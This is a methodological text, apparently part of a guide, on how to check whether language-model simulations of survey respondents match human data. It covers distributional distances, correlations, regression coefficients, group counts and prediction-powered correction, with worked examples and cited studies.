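| Simulation | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| The 1s become 2s | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The 1s become 5s | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Simulating strong opponents as strong supporters is a worse error than simulating them as mild opponents. Of four measures of the difference between distributions, only the Wasserstein distance is clearly larger for the worse error. Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence ignore the order of the answers, so they suit questions whose answers have no natural order, such as which party someone votes for. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic depends on the order, but not on how many points of the scale the gap covers.

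The measure used to compare two distributions can change the conclusion about how closely they match. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts in a security survey. The same model answers consistently looked closer to the experts' answers by Jensen–Shannon divergence than by a score based on chi-square.

### How far apart two human samples are

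Two samples of people also differ, even when researchers draw them from the same population. If the percentages in the example are true of the whole population, two samples will typically differ by about this much:

| People in each sample | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

A total variation distance of 0.15 is a clear mismatch when the simulation and the human survey each have 1,000 respondents. With 30 each, it is less than the typical distance between two human samples. Each demographic group therefore needs its own comparison between human samples.

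Researchers can estimate this floor from the distance between random halves of the human sample, which is about 1.4 times the distance between two full-sized samples. As with correlations, a perfect simulator that generates thousands of answers should be closer to the original human sample than a second human sample would be.

### Testing each group separately

Like effect sizes, distributions let researchers test a simulation one group at a time, because each group may contain hundreds of answers.

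One way to check whether a distance is larger than chance would produce is a permutation test. The researcher pools a group's human and simulated answers, shuffles the labels that mark which are which, and recalculates the distance. Repeating this thousands of times shows the range of distances that chance alone produces. If 100 people answer as in the example and 100 simulated respondents all answer 3, the observed total variation distance is 0.6, while the shuffled ones average about 0.08, so the test would clearly show that the simulation is wrong about that group.

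The study of four persuasion strategies had about 282 people per strategy. On a five-point question, two human samples of that size would typically differ by a total variation distance of about 0.06, so the study could have detected fairly small errors in the agents' distributions. Here too, a non-significant result doesn't prove a match, and comparing the agents' distance from the human data with the distance expected between two human samples is more informative than the p-value.

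### Answers that vary too little

*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites an early warning about reduced variation. Political scientists had ChatGPT 3.5 answer as 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies, rating how warmly each person felt towards groups such as Christians, Muslims and liberals on a scale from 0 to 100. The model's averages were close to the human ones and ranked the groups in much the same order, but its ratings of some groups varied far less than the human ratings did.

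The political scientists showed how this could mislead a researcher planning a study. Suppose the researcher wants to test whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. To have a 99% chance of detecting the growth, the study would need 33 people if the calculation used the simulated answers, but about 300 if it used the human answers. The numbers differ because the simulation exaggerated the growth (12.5 points instead of 7.8) and roughly halved the standard deviation (16.1 instead of 31.4).

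Models newer than ChatGPT 3.5 still give answers that vary too little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) divides the standard deviation of simulated answers to each question by that of the human answers. The median ratio was 0.49, 0.58 and 0.63 in three datasets. The first median leaves out 28 outcomes for which the model always gave the same answer, so the real compression was worse. In a fourth dataset, the election studies, the ratio was 0.99, but over only four questions. The answers from Pew's digital twins also varied too little, which made some opinions look nearly universal.

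Researchers can compare the spread between groups' averages in the same way, after removing the sampling noise from the human averages. Eriksson and colleagues did this with their split halves. The covariance between the halves' averages includes only the variation they share, so its square root estimates the true standard deviation. If a fifth of the variance between human averages is noise, a simulation whose averages have half the standard deviation of the human averages before this correction has 0.56 times as much after it.

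Giving the model more information about each person can bring simulated distributions closer to human ones. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) simulated 5,461 people over 50 in France, Germany and Spain with a small model, Qwen3-14B. Adding about 175 of each person's other survey answers to seven demographic facts reduced the average total variation distance over 15 questions from 0.42 to 0.28. That is still far above the floor, which would be about 0.03 for a five-option question with 1,000 people.

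One question asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest. Given only demographic facts, the model answered correctly for nearly everyone, whereas many human respondents got it wrong or said they didn't know. When it was also given the survey answers, the model made a few more mistakes, but still fewer than the humans did.

A model that predicts individual answers better can match the overall distribution of answers worse. When Garzón and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning model to predict whether people expected to work full-time after 63, its predictions correlated with individual answers at 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the better language-model simulation. But the distribution of its predictions was further from the human one, with a total variation distance of 0.60 instead of 0.33. Such models tend to predict a typical answer for each kind of person.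 *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) likewise found that their predictions closely matched human averages but varied much less than human answers.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, can restore much of the missing variation. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million answers from 210 American experiments for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. They fine-tuned two small open models on 170 of these and tested them on the other 40. They rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1, so a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 means a tenth of the scale.

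| Source of the answers | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Answers spread evenly over the scale | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after fine-tuning | 0.151 |
| People's answers, resampled | 0.125 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen matched the distribution of people's answers no better than answers spread evenly over the scale would. Fine-tuning cut its distance from the human distribution by 26%, to 13% below GPT-4o's. (These percentages are calculated from the scores in the table. Kolluri and colleagues give 36% and 15% in the abstract for the conference proceedings.) The other fine-tuned model, based on LLaMA, gave answers with a standard deviation of 0.195, almost the same as people's 0.192, while GPT-4o's was 0.154. Qwen's accuracy in predicting individuals' answers fell from 72.9% to 69.5% after fine-tuning, as one would expect when answers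 become more varied.

The gain was larger when the models were trained on other conditions of the same experiment. Training on three quarters of the conditions reduced LLaMA's distance for the remaining conditions from 0.219 to 0.063. This could help a researcher who already has human results for some messages predict the results for similar ones.

However, the human floor in the last row of the table is probably too high. Kolluri and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly redrawing people from the original samples and measuring the distance between the redrawn and original answers. The dataset has an average of about 480 answers per combination of condition and question, so that distance should be below 0.02. A floor of 0.125 would be right only if a typical combination had about ten answers or fewer. In the test on new conditions, LLaMA's distance of 0.063 was also well below the floor of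 0.090, and even a perfect simulator shouldn't average that far below it. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but these figures don't show that the models came close to human sampling error.

### Why relations between answers need separate checks

A simulation can match the human distribution of answers to every question and still get the relations between answers wrong. In this invented example, people and two simulations answer questions about a charge for disposable cups and a deposit on bottles.

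| Supports | Humans | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Only the cup charge | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Only the bottle deposit | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Neither | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Correlation between the answers | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

Each policy has 50% support in all three columns, so every distance calculated one question at a time is zero. But a city that wants to introduce both policies would underestimate the number of people who support both if it used the first simulation, and overestimate it if it used the second.

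The simplest check is to calculate the correlation between the answers to every pair of questions, once for people and once for the simulation, and compare the two lists. Researchers can also run the same regression on both sets of answers and compare the coefficients, which show how strongly each characteristic predicts an answer when the others stay the same.

Psychologists need a further check because they often measure a trait with several questions and average the answers into a scale. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the questions in a scale. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r̄* and equal variances, it is

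$$\alpha=\frac{k\,\bar r}{1+(k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Six questions that correlate with each other at 0.3 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72, and six that correlate at 0.6 have an alpha of 0.90. In a simulation, an alpha above the human value is an error because the simulated respondents are more consistent than people, even though a high alpha is usually good for a questionnaire. Factor analysis, which finds sets of questions whose answers vary together, can show whether the simulated answers divide into the same traits as the human ones.

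### Regression coefficients

The political scientists who tested ChatGPT 3.5 also used regressions to predict the ratings from characteristics such as age, education and party. About 48% of the coefficients from the simulated data differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. Choi and colleagues describe this as signs flipping in about a third of cases, but the reversed signs make up only about 15% of all the coefficients. With 7,530 people, even modest differences are statistically significant, so the reversed signs are the more serious problem.

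Garzón and colleagues repeated a regression that an earlier study of 270 working Americans had used to predict retirement saving from financial knowledge, how much people think about the future, and risk tolerance. The last column shows results for personas that included hundreds of survey answers. Asterisks mark significant coefficients.

| Predictor | Humans | Demographic personas | Survey-based personas |
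|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.51* | 0.60* | 0.83* |
| Future | 0.25* | 0.19* | 0.09* |
| Risk | 0.16* | 0.16* | 0.05 |
| Knowledge × future | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09* |
| Knowledge × risk | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Risk × future | 0.13* | −0.02 | −0.09* |
| Knowledge × future × risk | −0.19* | −0.05 | −0.09* |
| Share of variance explained | 59% | 81% | 85% |

The products in the table are interactions, which show whether one characteristic matters more when another is high. Garzón and colleagues emphasise that only the survey-based personas reproduced the interaction among all three characteristics. Its sign is right but its size is half that in the human data, and it is the only interaction these personas reproduced. Of their other two significant interactions, one has the wrong sign and the other is absent in people. The demographic personas were closer to the human data on the three main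 effects.

Both simulations made saving much too predictable, raising the explained variance from 59% to more than 80%. The personas came from a different survey than the 270 people, which may explain some of the discrepancies, but probably not an increase this large.

### When distributions and relations disagree

Choi and colleagues tested distributions, relations and individual accuracy on the same data. In a South Korean survey from May 2020, 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. The researchers calculated each person's discernment, the average rating of the true claims minus the average rating of the false ones. They correlated discernment with 12 characteristics, such as age and skepticism, and used Lin's concordance coefficient to compare the human correlations with the simulated ones.

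They set aside 74 people as a pilot sample that some of the methods could learn from, and tested every method on the other 1,392.

| Method | Wasserstein distance for discernment | Concordance of the 12 correlations | Individual r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only, all claims in one prompt | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| Profile only, one claim per prompt | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Five people's answers as examples, all claims in one prompt | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
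| Fine-tuned on the pilot, with a classifier | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The method in the third row matched the distribution about twice as well as the one in the second, but reproduced the correlations much less accurately. It got the sign right for only 7 of the 12, and its correlations were on average about half as strong as people's. With one claim per prompt, the model got 10 signs right, but its correlations were about 1.5 times as strong as people's. A researcher who compared only distributions would have picked the wrong method for studying who believes false claims.

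*Beyond the Mean* reports in its conference abstract that the best method "across nearly all axes" was fine-tuning with a classifier, a small added network that picks one of the answer options. Its advantage is clear only for the distribution. For the correlations, its 95% interval (0.76 to 0.89) overlaps that of the one-claim prompts (0.71 to 0.85), which needed no pilot. Without the classifier, fine-tuning gave a distance of 0.63, nearly as large as the worst method's. Among the 215 conservatives in the test sample, the best method's concordance fell to 0.40, though the interval was wide (0.00 to 0.65). All the results come from one pilot sample and one training run per fine-tuned model, so a different pilot sample of 74 people might change the ranking of the methods.

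### An audit of 37 models

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) ran more thorough checks on 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The human data were answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about engagement, performance and attitudes to change at work. Each model answered as 100 of these employees, based on 11 facts about each.

The overall score combines distributions (25%), correlations between questions (25%), Cronbach's alpha (20%), an indirect effect (20%) and differences between demographic groups (10%). The indirect effect is how much attitudes to change influence performance through engagement.

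The researchers also scored real people and simple statistical samplers. One sampler draws each answer independently from the human distribution for that question. Another, a Gaussian copula, draws correlated numbers from bell curves and converts them into answers to reproduce both the distributions and the correlations of the data it is based on.

| Source of the answers | Distributions | Correlations | Overall score |
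|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 people | 0.996 | 0.923 | 0.886 |
| 53 people held out from the reference data | 0.981 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| Copula based on the other 163 people | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.824 |
| Best language model (MiniMax-M3) | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.814 |
| Independent draws | 0.997 | 0.011 | 0.444 |

The independent draws have almost perfect distributions but no realistic relations between answers. Although MiniMax-M3 has by far the worst distributions in the table, its overall score is close to that of the held-out people, mainly because it matched the indirect effect almost exactly. It is the best of 37 models, and the median model scored only about 0.71.

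Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė stress that the best model only matches a copula sampler, which contains no language model. The comparison favours the sampler because the reference data include the 163 people whose answers it used, while the models had no access to anyone's answers. The sampler also can't answer questions that people haven't answered yet, and doing so is the main reason to use a language model. Its score still shows that a simulation can pass these checks by copying statistical patterns, without any information about what the questions mean.

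The score for correlations is a Pearson correlation calculated over all 2,278 pairs of questions, so it doesn't fall when a model makes every relation too strong by the same factor. Models often did make relations too strong in the audit's other checks. By a common criterion, 67% of the pairs of traits within a questionnaire were too closely related in the models' answers to count as separate, compared with 33% in people's. Cronbach's alpha was higher for models than for people in 79% of comparisons. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a similar result by Shi and Haupt, whose simulated philosophers' answers correlated too strongly across questions.

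Factor analysis can also make a simulation look better than it is. For the questionnaire on engagement, the models' factors matched the human ones at an average of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. But the match was still 0.76 after the researchers randomly shuffled the questions, and 10 of the 37 models did no better than chance. For the questionnaire on performance, shuffling lowered the match from 0.83 to 0.37, so the models had reproduced real structure there.

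A model can get a good overall score and still fail two further tests. In the first, a simple classifier separated simulated from real respondents almost perfectly for every model, but couldn't do so for the copula. In the second, the researchers fitted a regression to each model's answers and used it to predict real people's performance ratings. For 20 of the 37 models, including MiniMax-M3, the predictions were worse than predicting the average rating for everybody. For four models, they were about as good as those from a regression fitted to human answers.

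### Good distributions with the wrong order

A small distributional distance doesn't show that a simulation ranks conditions correctly. Gemini's ratings of personal-care products, for example, were realistic but nearly identical across products. A simulation can even reverse the order. Suppose four messages produce average ratings of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 on a five-point scale, and a simulation reproduces the four distributions but assigns them to the messages in reverse order. If the distributions differ only by small shifts in the same direction, the Wasserstein distances equal the differences between the averages, which are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The mean distance of 0.2 is only slightly above the 0.17 that typically separates two samples of 100 people, but the correlation between the simulated and human averages is −1.

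A method can also score better on distributions but be less useful for comparing conditions. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models repeat an unpublished 2010 experiment on how Koreans buy instant noodles. The models reproduced the differences between conditions reasonably well, but none beat a simple baseline at matching the distribution of quantities bought. The baseline pooled all the human answers and used the resulting distribution for every condition, so it would not help a company choose between them.

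## Designing a validation with few groups, and correcting simulated results with human data

Whether a simulation is good enough depends on its intended use, so a validation should start from that use. For example, the pooled baseline in the noodle experiment would still suit a company that only wants to know how much its customers buy overall.

### Matching checks to uses

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* turns this idea into a framework that assesses three properties separately: how well a simulation predicts individuals' answers, how closely it reproduces the distribution of answers, and whether it preserves the group differences and relations that the planned analysis needs. The framework has no overall score, because good distributions can't make up for wrong group differences if a researcher wants to study those differences. In a simulation of more than 10,000 Europeans'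 attitudes to AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individual answers best of four language models, but GPT-4.1 mini usually came closer to the human distributions.

The Artificial Societies Benchmark, by Chidichimo and colleagues, is larger, with 11 tests, 20 sources of human data and nine models. All four researchers work for Artificial Societies, a company with a commercial interest in simulated respondents, though their results don't make the models look good. Qwen, for example, came closest to the human distributions on a set of personality questions, but in another dataset it agreed with opposite statements about itself 24% of the time, compared with 8% for people. The benchmark has no universal pass mark, and researchers choose the tests their analysis requires. All the human data are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

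*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper partly by the same company's staff, argues that most clients want to know what people will do, and that surveys measure this poorly. It also objects that researchers cite evidence from exploratory uses, such as checking the wording of questions, to support forecasts of how a population will respond to a new policy.

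For a city planning a charge on disposable cups, these frameworks suggest the following checks.

| What the city wants to do | What to compare with human data |
|---|---|
| Pick the best message | The order of the messages' effects on one outcome |
| Decide whether any message is worth paying for | The size of each effect, with a margin of error set beforehand |
| Estimate the percentage who support the charge | The percentage itself, then the whole distribution |
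| Find out which residents object most | The size of the differences between groups, with enough people in each |
| Learn whether supporters of the charge also support a bottle deposit | The correlation between the two answers |
| Predict how many people will bring their own cup | Records of what people did |

A correlation between group averages is a natural measure only for the first of these, and even there it needs enough messages.

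### How many groups to plan for

Fisher's interval for r also shows how many groups a study needs. Suppose a researcher wants the lower end of the 95% interval to stay above 0.5. With *z* as Fisher's transformation of r, the required number of groups is

$$k=3+\left(\frac{1.96}{z(r)-z(0.5)}\right)^2$$

For r = 0.8, *z* is 1.099, and for 0.5 it is 0.549, so *k* is 3 + (1.96 / 0.549)², or about 16. This assumes the study observes exactly 0.8. If 0.8 is the expected correlation, the observed one will be lower about half the time, and the interval will then include 0.5. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes 0.5, 1.96 becomes 2.80.

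| Correlation | Groups needed if the study observes it | Groups needed for an 80% chance if it is the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 41 | 81 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 8 |

Sampling noise in the human averages raises these numbers. If the true correlation is 0.9 but the human averages have a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlation is only about 0.8, and the researcher needs roughly twice as many groups. To reach a reliability of *R*, each group needs

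$$n=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\times\frac{R}{1-R}$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers and τ that of the true group averages. If σ is 10 points and τ is 2, a reliability of 0.8 takes 100 people per group, or 1,600 for 16 groups. If τ is 1, it takes 6,400.

The study of European attitudes shows how much the choice of groups can matter. On attitudes to specific uses of AI at work, GPT-4.1 mini's averages correlated with human averages at 0.88 across age groups and 0.91 across education groups, but at only 0.19 across the 27 countries of the European Union. The difference need not be due to chance, because age and education often have simple gradients that a model can get right from a stereotype, while 27 countries have no obvious order. Whatever the reason, someone who had seen only the age and education results would have expected too high a correlation across countries.

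*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* therefore reports every correlation over a few groups together with the average error and the ratio of the simulated to the human spread between groups. Grok 4.1 Fast, for instance, had a correlation of 0.996 across education groups on the perceived effects of AI at work. But its average error was 0.42 on a scale from 1 to 4, and its spread between groups was 2.6 times the human spread.

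### Using several questions

A researcher who can't add groups can ask each group more questions. Twelve groups and nine questions give 108 averages, or cells, at little extra cost. But a single correlation over all 108 can hide a simulation's inability to rank the groups, as it can when effects are pooled over many experiments. Suppose four groups each see a different message and answer the same three questions. The average answers to the questions are 2, 4 and 6, and on each question the four groups differ from the average by −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. A simulation that gets the three question averages right but reverses the order of the groups on every question has a correlation of −1 within each question and 0.96 over all 12 cells.

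A multilevel model keeps the two kinds of difference apart. For group *g* and question *q*, one version is

$$h_{gq}=a_q+u_g+(b+v_q)(s_{gq}-\bar s_q)+e_{gq}$$

Here *h* and *s* are the human and simulated averages, and *a_q* is the human level for each question, which removes the easy differences between questions from the comparison. The group effect *u_g* allows for a message that does better or worse than predicted on every question, so nine similar questions don't count as nine independent confirmations. The slope *b* is how much the human averages rise, within a question, for each one-point rise in the simulated averages. It is 1 for a perfect simulator and 0 for one whose averages don't help predict the order of the human averages. The slope can differ between questions by *v_q*, and *e_gq* is the remaining error, including sampling noise.

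The model also gives a more realistic measure of uncertainty. Suppose the slopes for individual questions have a true standard deviation of 0.4, and the study estimates each one with a standard error of 0.3. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the average slope over nine questions is √((0.4² + 0.3²) / 9), or 0.17. Adding groups reduces only the 0.3, so even with unlimited groups the standard error would be 0.13. Asking 36 questions instead of nine, with the original number of groups, lowers it from 0.17 to 0.08. In practice the errors are usually related, because the same people answer all the questions. The model should allow for that, or the researcher should give different questions to different people.

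If the aim is to predict responses to new messages, adding more questions or respondents doesn't make up for having too few messages.

Each combination of question and demographic group also needs enough people. Chidichimo and colleagues required at least 30. In one of their datasets, only one of 400 combinations had that many, and in another, none did.

### Leaving one group out, and baselines

With few groups, researchers should recalculate r without each group in turn. In the original cup-charge example, r over all four groups is 0.89. Removing either the control group or the group shown the message about neighbours lowers it to 0.76, while removing either of the other two groups raises it to 0.96.

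A more demanding use of the same idea is to predict each group's human average. The researcher fits a line from simulated to human averages on three of the groups, uses it to predict the fourth, and repeats this for each group. In the example, the predictions are exactly right for the control group and the message about neighbours, and off by 0.67 points for the other two, an RMSE of 0.47. Predicting each group from the mean of the other three human averages, without any simulation, has an RMSE of 1.05. The simulation more than halves the error, which is more useful to know than the correlation, though with four groups this could still be luck.

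A good validation includes a baseline like this one, chosen in advance. Kutzner and colleagues recommend comparing personas with the known rates for each demographic group and with the same model given no persona. For treatment effects, the obvious baseline is a prediction of no effect. In one of the benchmark's experiments, researchers varied who delivered a policy argument and asked people to rate it from 0 to 10. Over 24 comparisons, the human effects averaged 0.52 points in size, so predicting zero every time would have been off by 0.52 points on average. Grok's predictions were off by 0.23 points on average, better than this baseline, and Claude's were off by 1.10, which was worse.

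Researchers with some human data can also use a conventional statistical model as a baseline. In the European study, a random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) predicted the averages of age and education groups to within about 0.01 points, with correlations of at least 0.998. The language models' errors ranged from 0.03 to 0.70. The random forest had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers to the same questions, but its results show that a correlation of 0.98 across such groups is not hard to reach. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a fairer measure, the equivalent sample size, which is the smallest number of human observations a simple algorithm needs to predict as well as the language model does. If that number is 40, a researcher who can afford to survey 200 people doesn't need the simulation.

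### Fixing the model and prompt first

Researchers who simulate respondents have to choose a model, a temperature, the facts in each persona, and whether to ask the questions together or separately. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tested how much such choices matter. Eighty-five people had answered one questionnaire on whether the world is just and another on their gut feelings about Black and white Americans, and their scores on the two correlated at 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, and the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78.

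The most accurate version, which used GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave a correlation of 0.24. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed this to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00. With 85 respondents, sampling noise explains part of these changes, but it cannot explain the full range. Human samples this small are unreliable too. When Cummins split the 85 people in half, the two halves' correlations typically differed by 0.24, about the same as the typical error of a simulation.

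Cummins also repeated a test from the study by Argyle and colleagues that introduced algorithmic fidelity, which compares how strongly pairs of political and demographic answers are related among people and in the simulation. The original agreement was r = 0.72. Of 66 alternative versions, 53 produced enough answers to analyse, and their agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. All the choices were defensible, so a researcher could have justified almost any conclusion.

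The versions that did best on one measure often did badly on others, so researchers can't simply copy the best settings from an earlier study. Cummins advises them to state the intended use, the human benchmark and the measure of success before generating answers, and to preregister them if possible. They should then report results for all the reasonable versions, or choose one version on part of the human data and test it on the rest.

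This last step matters most when samples are small. Cummins chose the best of the 252 versions using half of the 85 people. That version's error in the correlation between the questionnaires was 0.003 on that half and 0.381 on the other. In the political data, with 500 people, the chosen version's agreement fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

In a study of messages, the researcher should hold out messages as well as people, because testing a prompt on new respondents doesn't show whether it works for new messages. With 16 messages, the researcher could use six to choose the prompt and the calibration slope, then test both once on the other ten.

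### The four-strategy study, redesigned

Doudkin and colleagues' budget of 1,129 human participants was too small to rank strategies reliably. If the true effects differ by as little as in the earlier example, which needed about 4,400 people per strategy, ranking 16 strategies would take 71,000 people, and no statistical method could make a ranking from 1,129 reliable.

But the budget was large enough to test the size of the effect. The researchers could have given half the participants no persuasion, which the original design didn't do, and divided the other half among 16 strategies. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average effect is about 0.6 points. The agents exaggerated intentions by about 10 points, which would be about 17 standard errors from zero. The study could also have shown agreement between agents and humans if there was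 any. The 90% interval would extend about 1 point either side of the estimate, so an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points could pass if the observed error were below 1 point.

Using 16 strategies instead of four barely reduces the precision of this average and makes it depend less on any one strategy. The researchers should draw the strategies from a list of candidates without first picking the ones that work best on agents. Each agent should have a real participant's profile and go into the same group as that participant. The researchers would fix the model and prompts, run the agents and publish the predictions before questioning anyone.

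The main result would be the difference between the agents' average effect and the human average effect, compared with the error of predicting no effect. A multilevel model over the 16 strategies and nine outcomes could then test whether the agents' ranking of the strategies has any value. With about 35 people per strategy, the model's estimate would probably have a wide interval, and the researchers should say so in advance so that an inconclusive result isn't mistaken for a failure or a success.

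### What a pass permits

Researchers would like to use agents that pass validation for other strategies, topics or populations without collecting more human data. Hullman and colleagues object to this practice, but they draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues to set out two conditions that would justify it.

The first condition is that the model's training data contain none of the material it may be tested on or used for. If the model had seen the published experiments used to validate it, its accuracy on them overstates its accuracy on a new, unpublished one. Developers of the largest commercial models don't publish their training data, so researchers can usually satisfy this condition only by testing on material newer than the model.

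The other condition concerns errors that vary with whatever the researcher is studying. Hullman and colleagues use the example of a study of political affiliation and donations. Suppose Democrats give $20 on average and Republicans give $24, and a simulation puts the figures at $19 and $25. If the groups are equally large, the average error is zero and each group's average is off by only a dollar. But the simulated difference is $6 instead of $4, which is 50% too large. In general, when a regression uses simulated answers in place of real ones, the error in the coefficient of a variable *Z* is

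$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where ε is the simulated answer minus the real one. Small errors therefore matter if they rise or fall with *Z*, and large ones may not matter if they don't.

Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a language model labelled items with 90% accuracy. When the researchers used the labels in a regression as if they were correct, the estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time. Coverage of 40% corresponds to a bias of about 2.2 standard errors. Labelling four times as many items would halve the standard error without changing the bias, so coverage would fall below 1%. More simulated data would likewise narrow the confidence interval around a biased estimate.

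One way around the training-data problem is to define in advance every case the result should apply to. A city could write 60 messages, pick 20 at random, and test those on residents. If it uses ten of them to choose the prompt, the other ten give an unbiased estimate of the simulation's average accuracy over the remaining messages, even if the model has memorised some of the messages. The estimate applies only to those 60 messages, and it doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Manning and Horton that used a similar approach with variations of economic games.

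This standard is arguably stricter than the one social scientists apply to themselves, since they generalise from students to adults, and from one set of messages to another, without any guarantee. GPT-4's record on 70 experiments, including unpublished ones, is likewise evidence about the 71st, though not proof. A good record is a reasonable basis for forecasting the results of similar experiments. The argument is weaker for research that reports an effect with a confidence interval, because the interval requires a known error rate, which a record on other experiments can't supply.

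Matching human survey answers is also weak evidence that a simulation can predict behaviour. Kutzner and colleagues note that people overstate what they would pay and that their reports of environmentally friendly behaviour correlate only moderately with what they do. A simulation could match every answer about the cup charge and still give the city a wrong estimate of how many people will bring their own cup.

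### Correcting simulated answers

Researchers can avoid having to trust the simulation by collecting some human answers to the same question and using them to correct it. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. It needs *n* people who have answered the question, a simulated answer for each of them, and simulated answers for *N* other people from the same population. For an average, the estimate is

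$$\hat\theta=\bar Y-\lambda\left(\bar f_n-\bar f_N\right)$$

where $\bar Y$ is the average human answer, $\bar f_n$ the average simulated answer for the same people, and $\bar f_N$ the average for the others. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the simulation counts.

Suppose four residents rate the cup charge from 1 to 7, and the city has a digital twin of each.

| Resident | Human answer | Twin's answer |
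|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The twins of 1,000 other residents average 5.0. The four residents' twins are half a point more favourable, which suggests that the city happened to question people who like the charge more than most. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.0 − (5.5 − 5.0), or 3.5. Subtracting the twins' average error of 1.5 from 5.0 gives the same result. With λ = 0, the city ignores the twins and the estimate is 4.0.

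The twins' exaggeration cancels out, because it raises both simulated averages equally. What remains is information about whether the people questioned are typical, and the best λ depends on how good that information is. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-\lambda f)}{n}$$

and it is smallest when

$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\times\frac{N}{N+n}$$

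In the table, this gives a λ of 0.4 and an estimate of 3.8. Compared with using the human answers alone, this lowers the variance by about 8%, while λ = 1 would raise it by about 10% because the twins' individual errors would add more noise than their information removes. Four people are far too few to estimate λ in practice, but the arithmetic is the same with 400.

Researchers can correct a treatment effect by correcting the average in each condition and then taking the difference. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive estimators for randomised experiments with predictions for every participant and human outcomes for only some of them. The estimates are unbiased even in small samples, and one version uses a separately chosen λ for each condition.

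### Why the gains are small

If *N* is much larger than *n* and λ is at its best value, the variance falls by the square of the correlation between human and simulated answers across individuals. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives this as a rule of thumb for planning and finds that it works well except in very small samples, with fewer than 20 human answers. The number of human answers that the combined data are worth, the effective sample size, is then

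$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1-r^2}$$

An individual-level correlation of 0.2, about the average for digital twins in the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, makes 100 human answers as informative as 104. A correlation of 0.5 makes them as informative as 133, and a correlation of 0.71 makes them as informative as 200. The formula doesn't include the group-level correlation, so a simulation can match group averages almost perfectly and still add almost nothing to a survey of people.

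The results so far fit this pattern. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which gave estimates as precise as those from at most 11,275 human decisions alone. A correlation of about 0.35 between individual human and predicted decisions would produce that gain.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried the method on three questions from two American surveys, using 100 human answers to each. One question asked what people had eaten in the past day, and the other two were about living standards and the Supreme Court. They generated answers in four ways, two of them with fine-tuning, using small models such as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. The table gives the range of results across the three questions and the four ways of generating answers.

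| Method | Error in the average | Change in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 7% to 181% | not valid |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 3% to 38% | −14% to −73% |
| Corrected, best λ | 2% to 8% | +1% to +14% |

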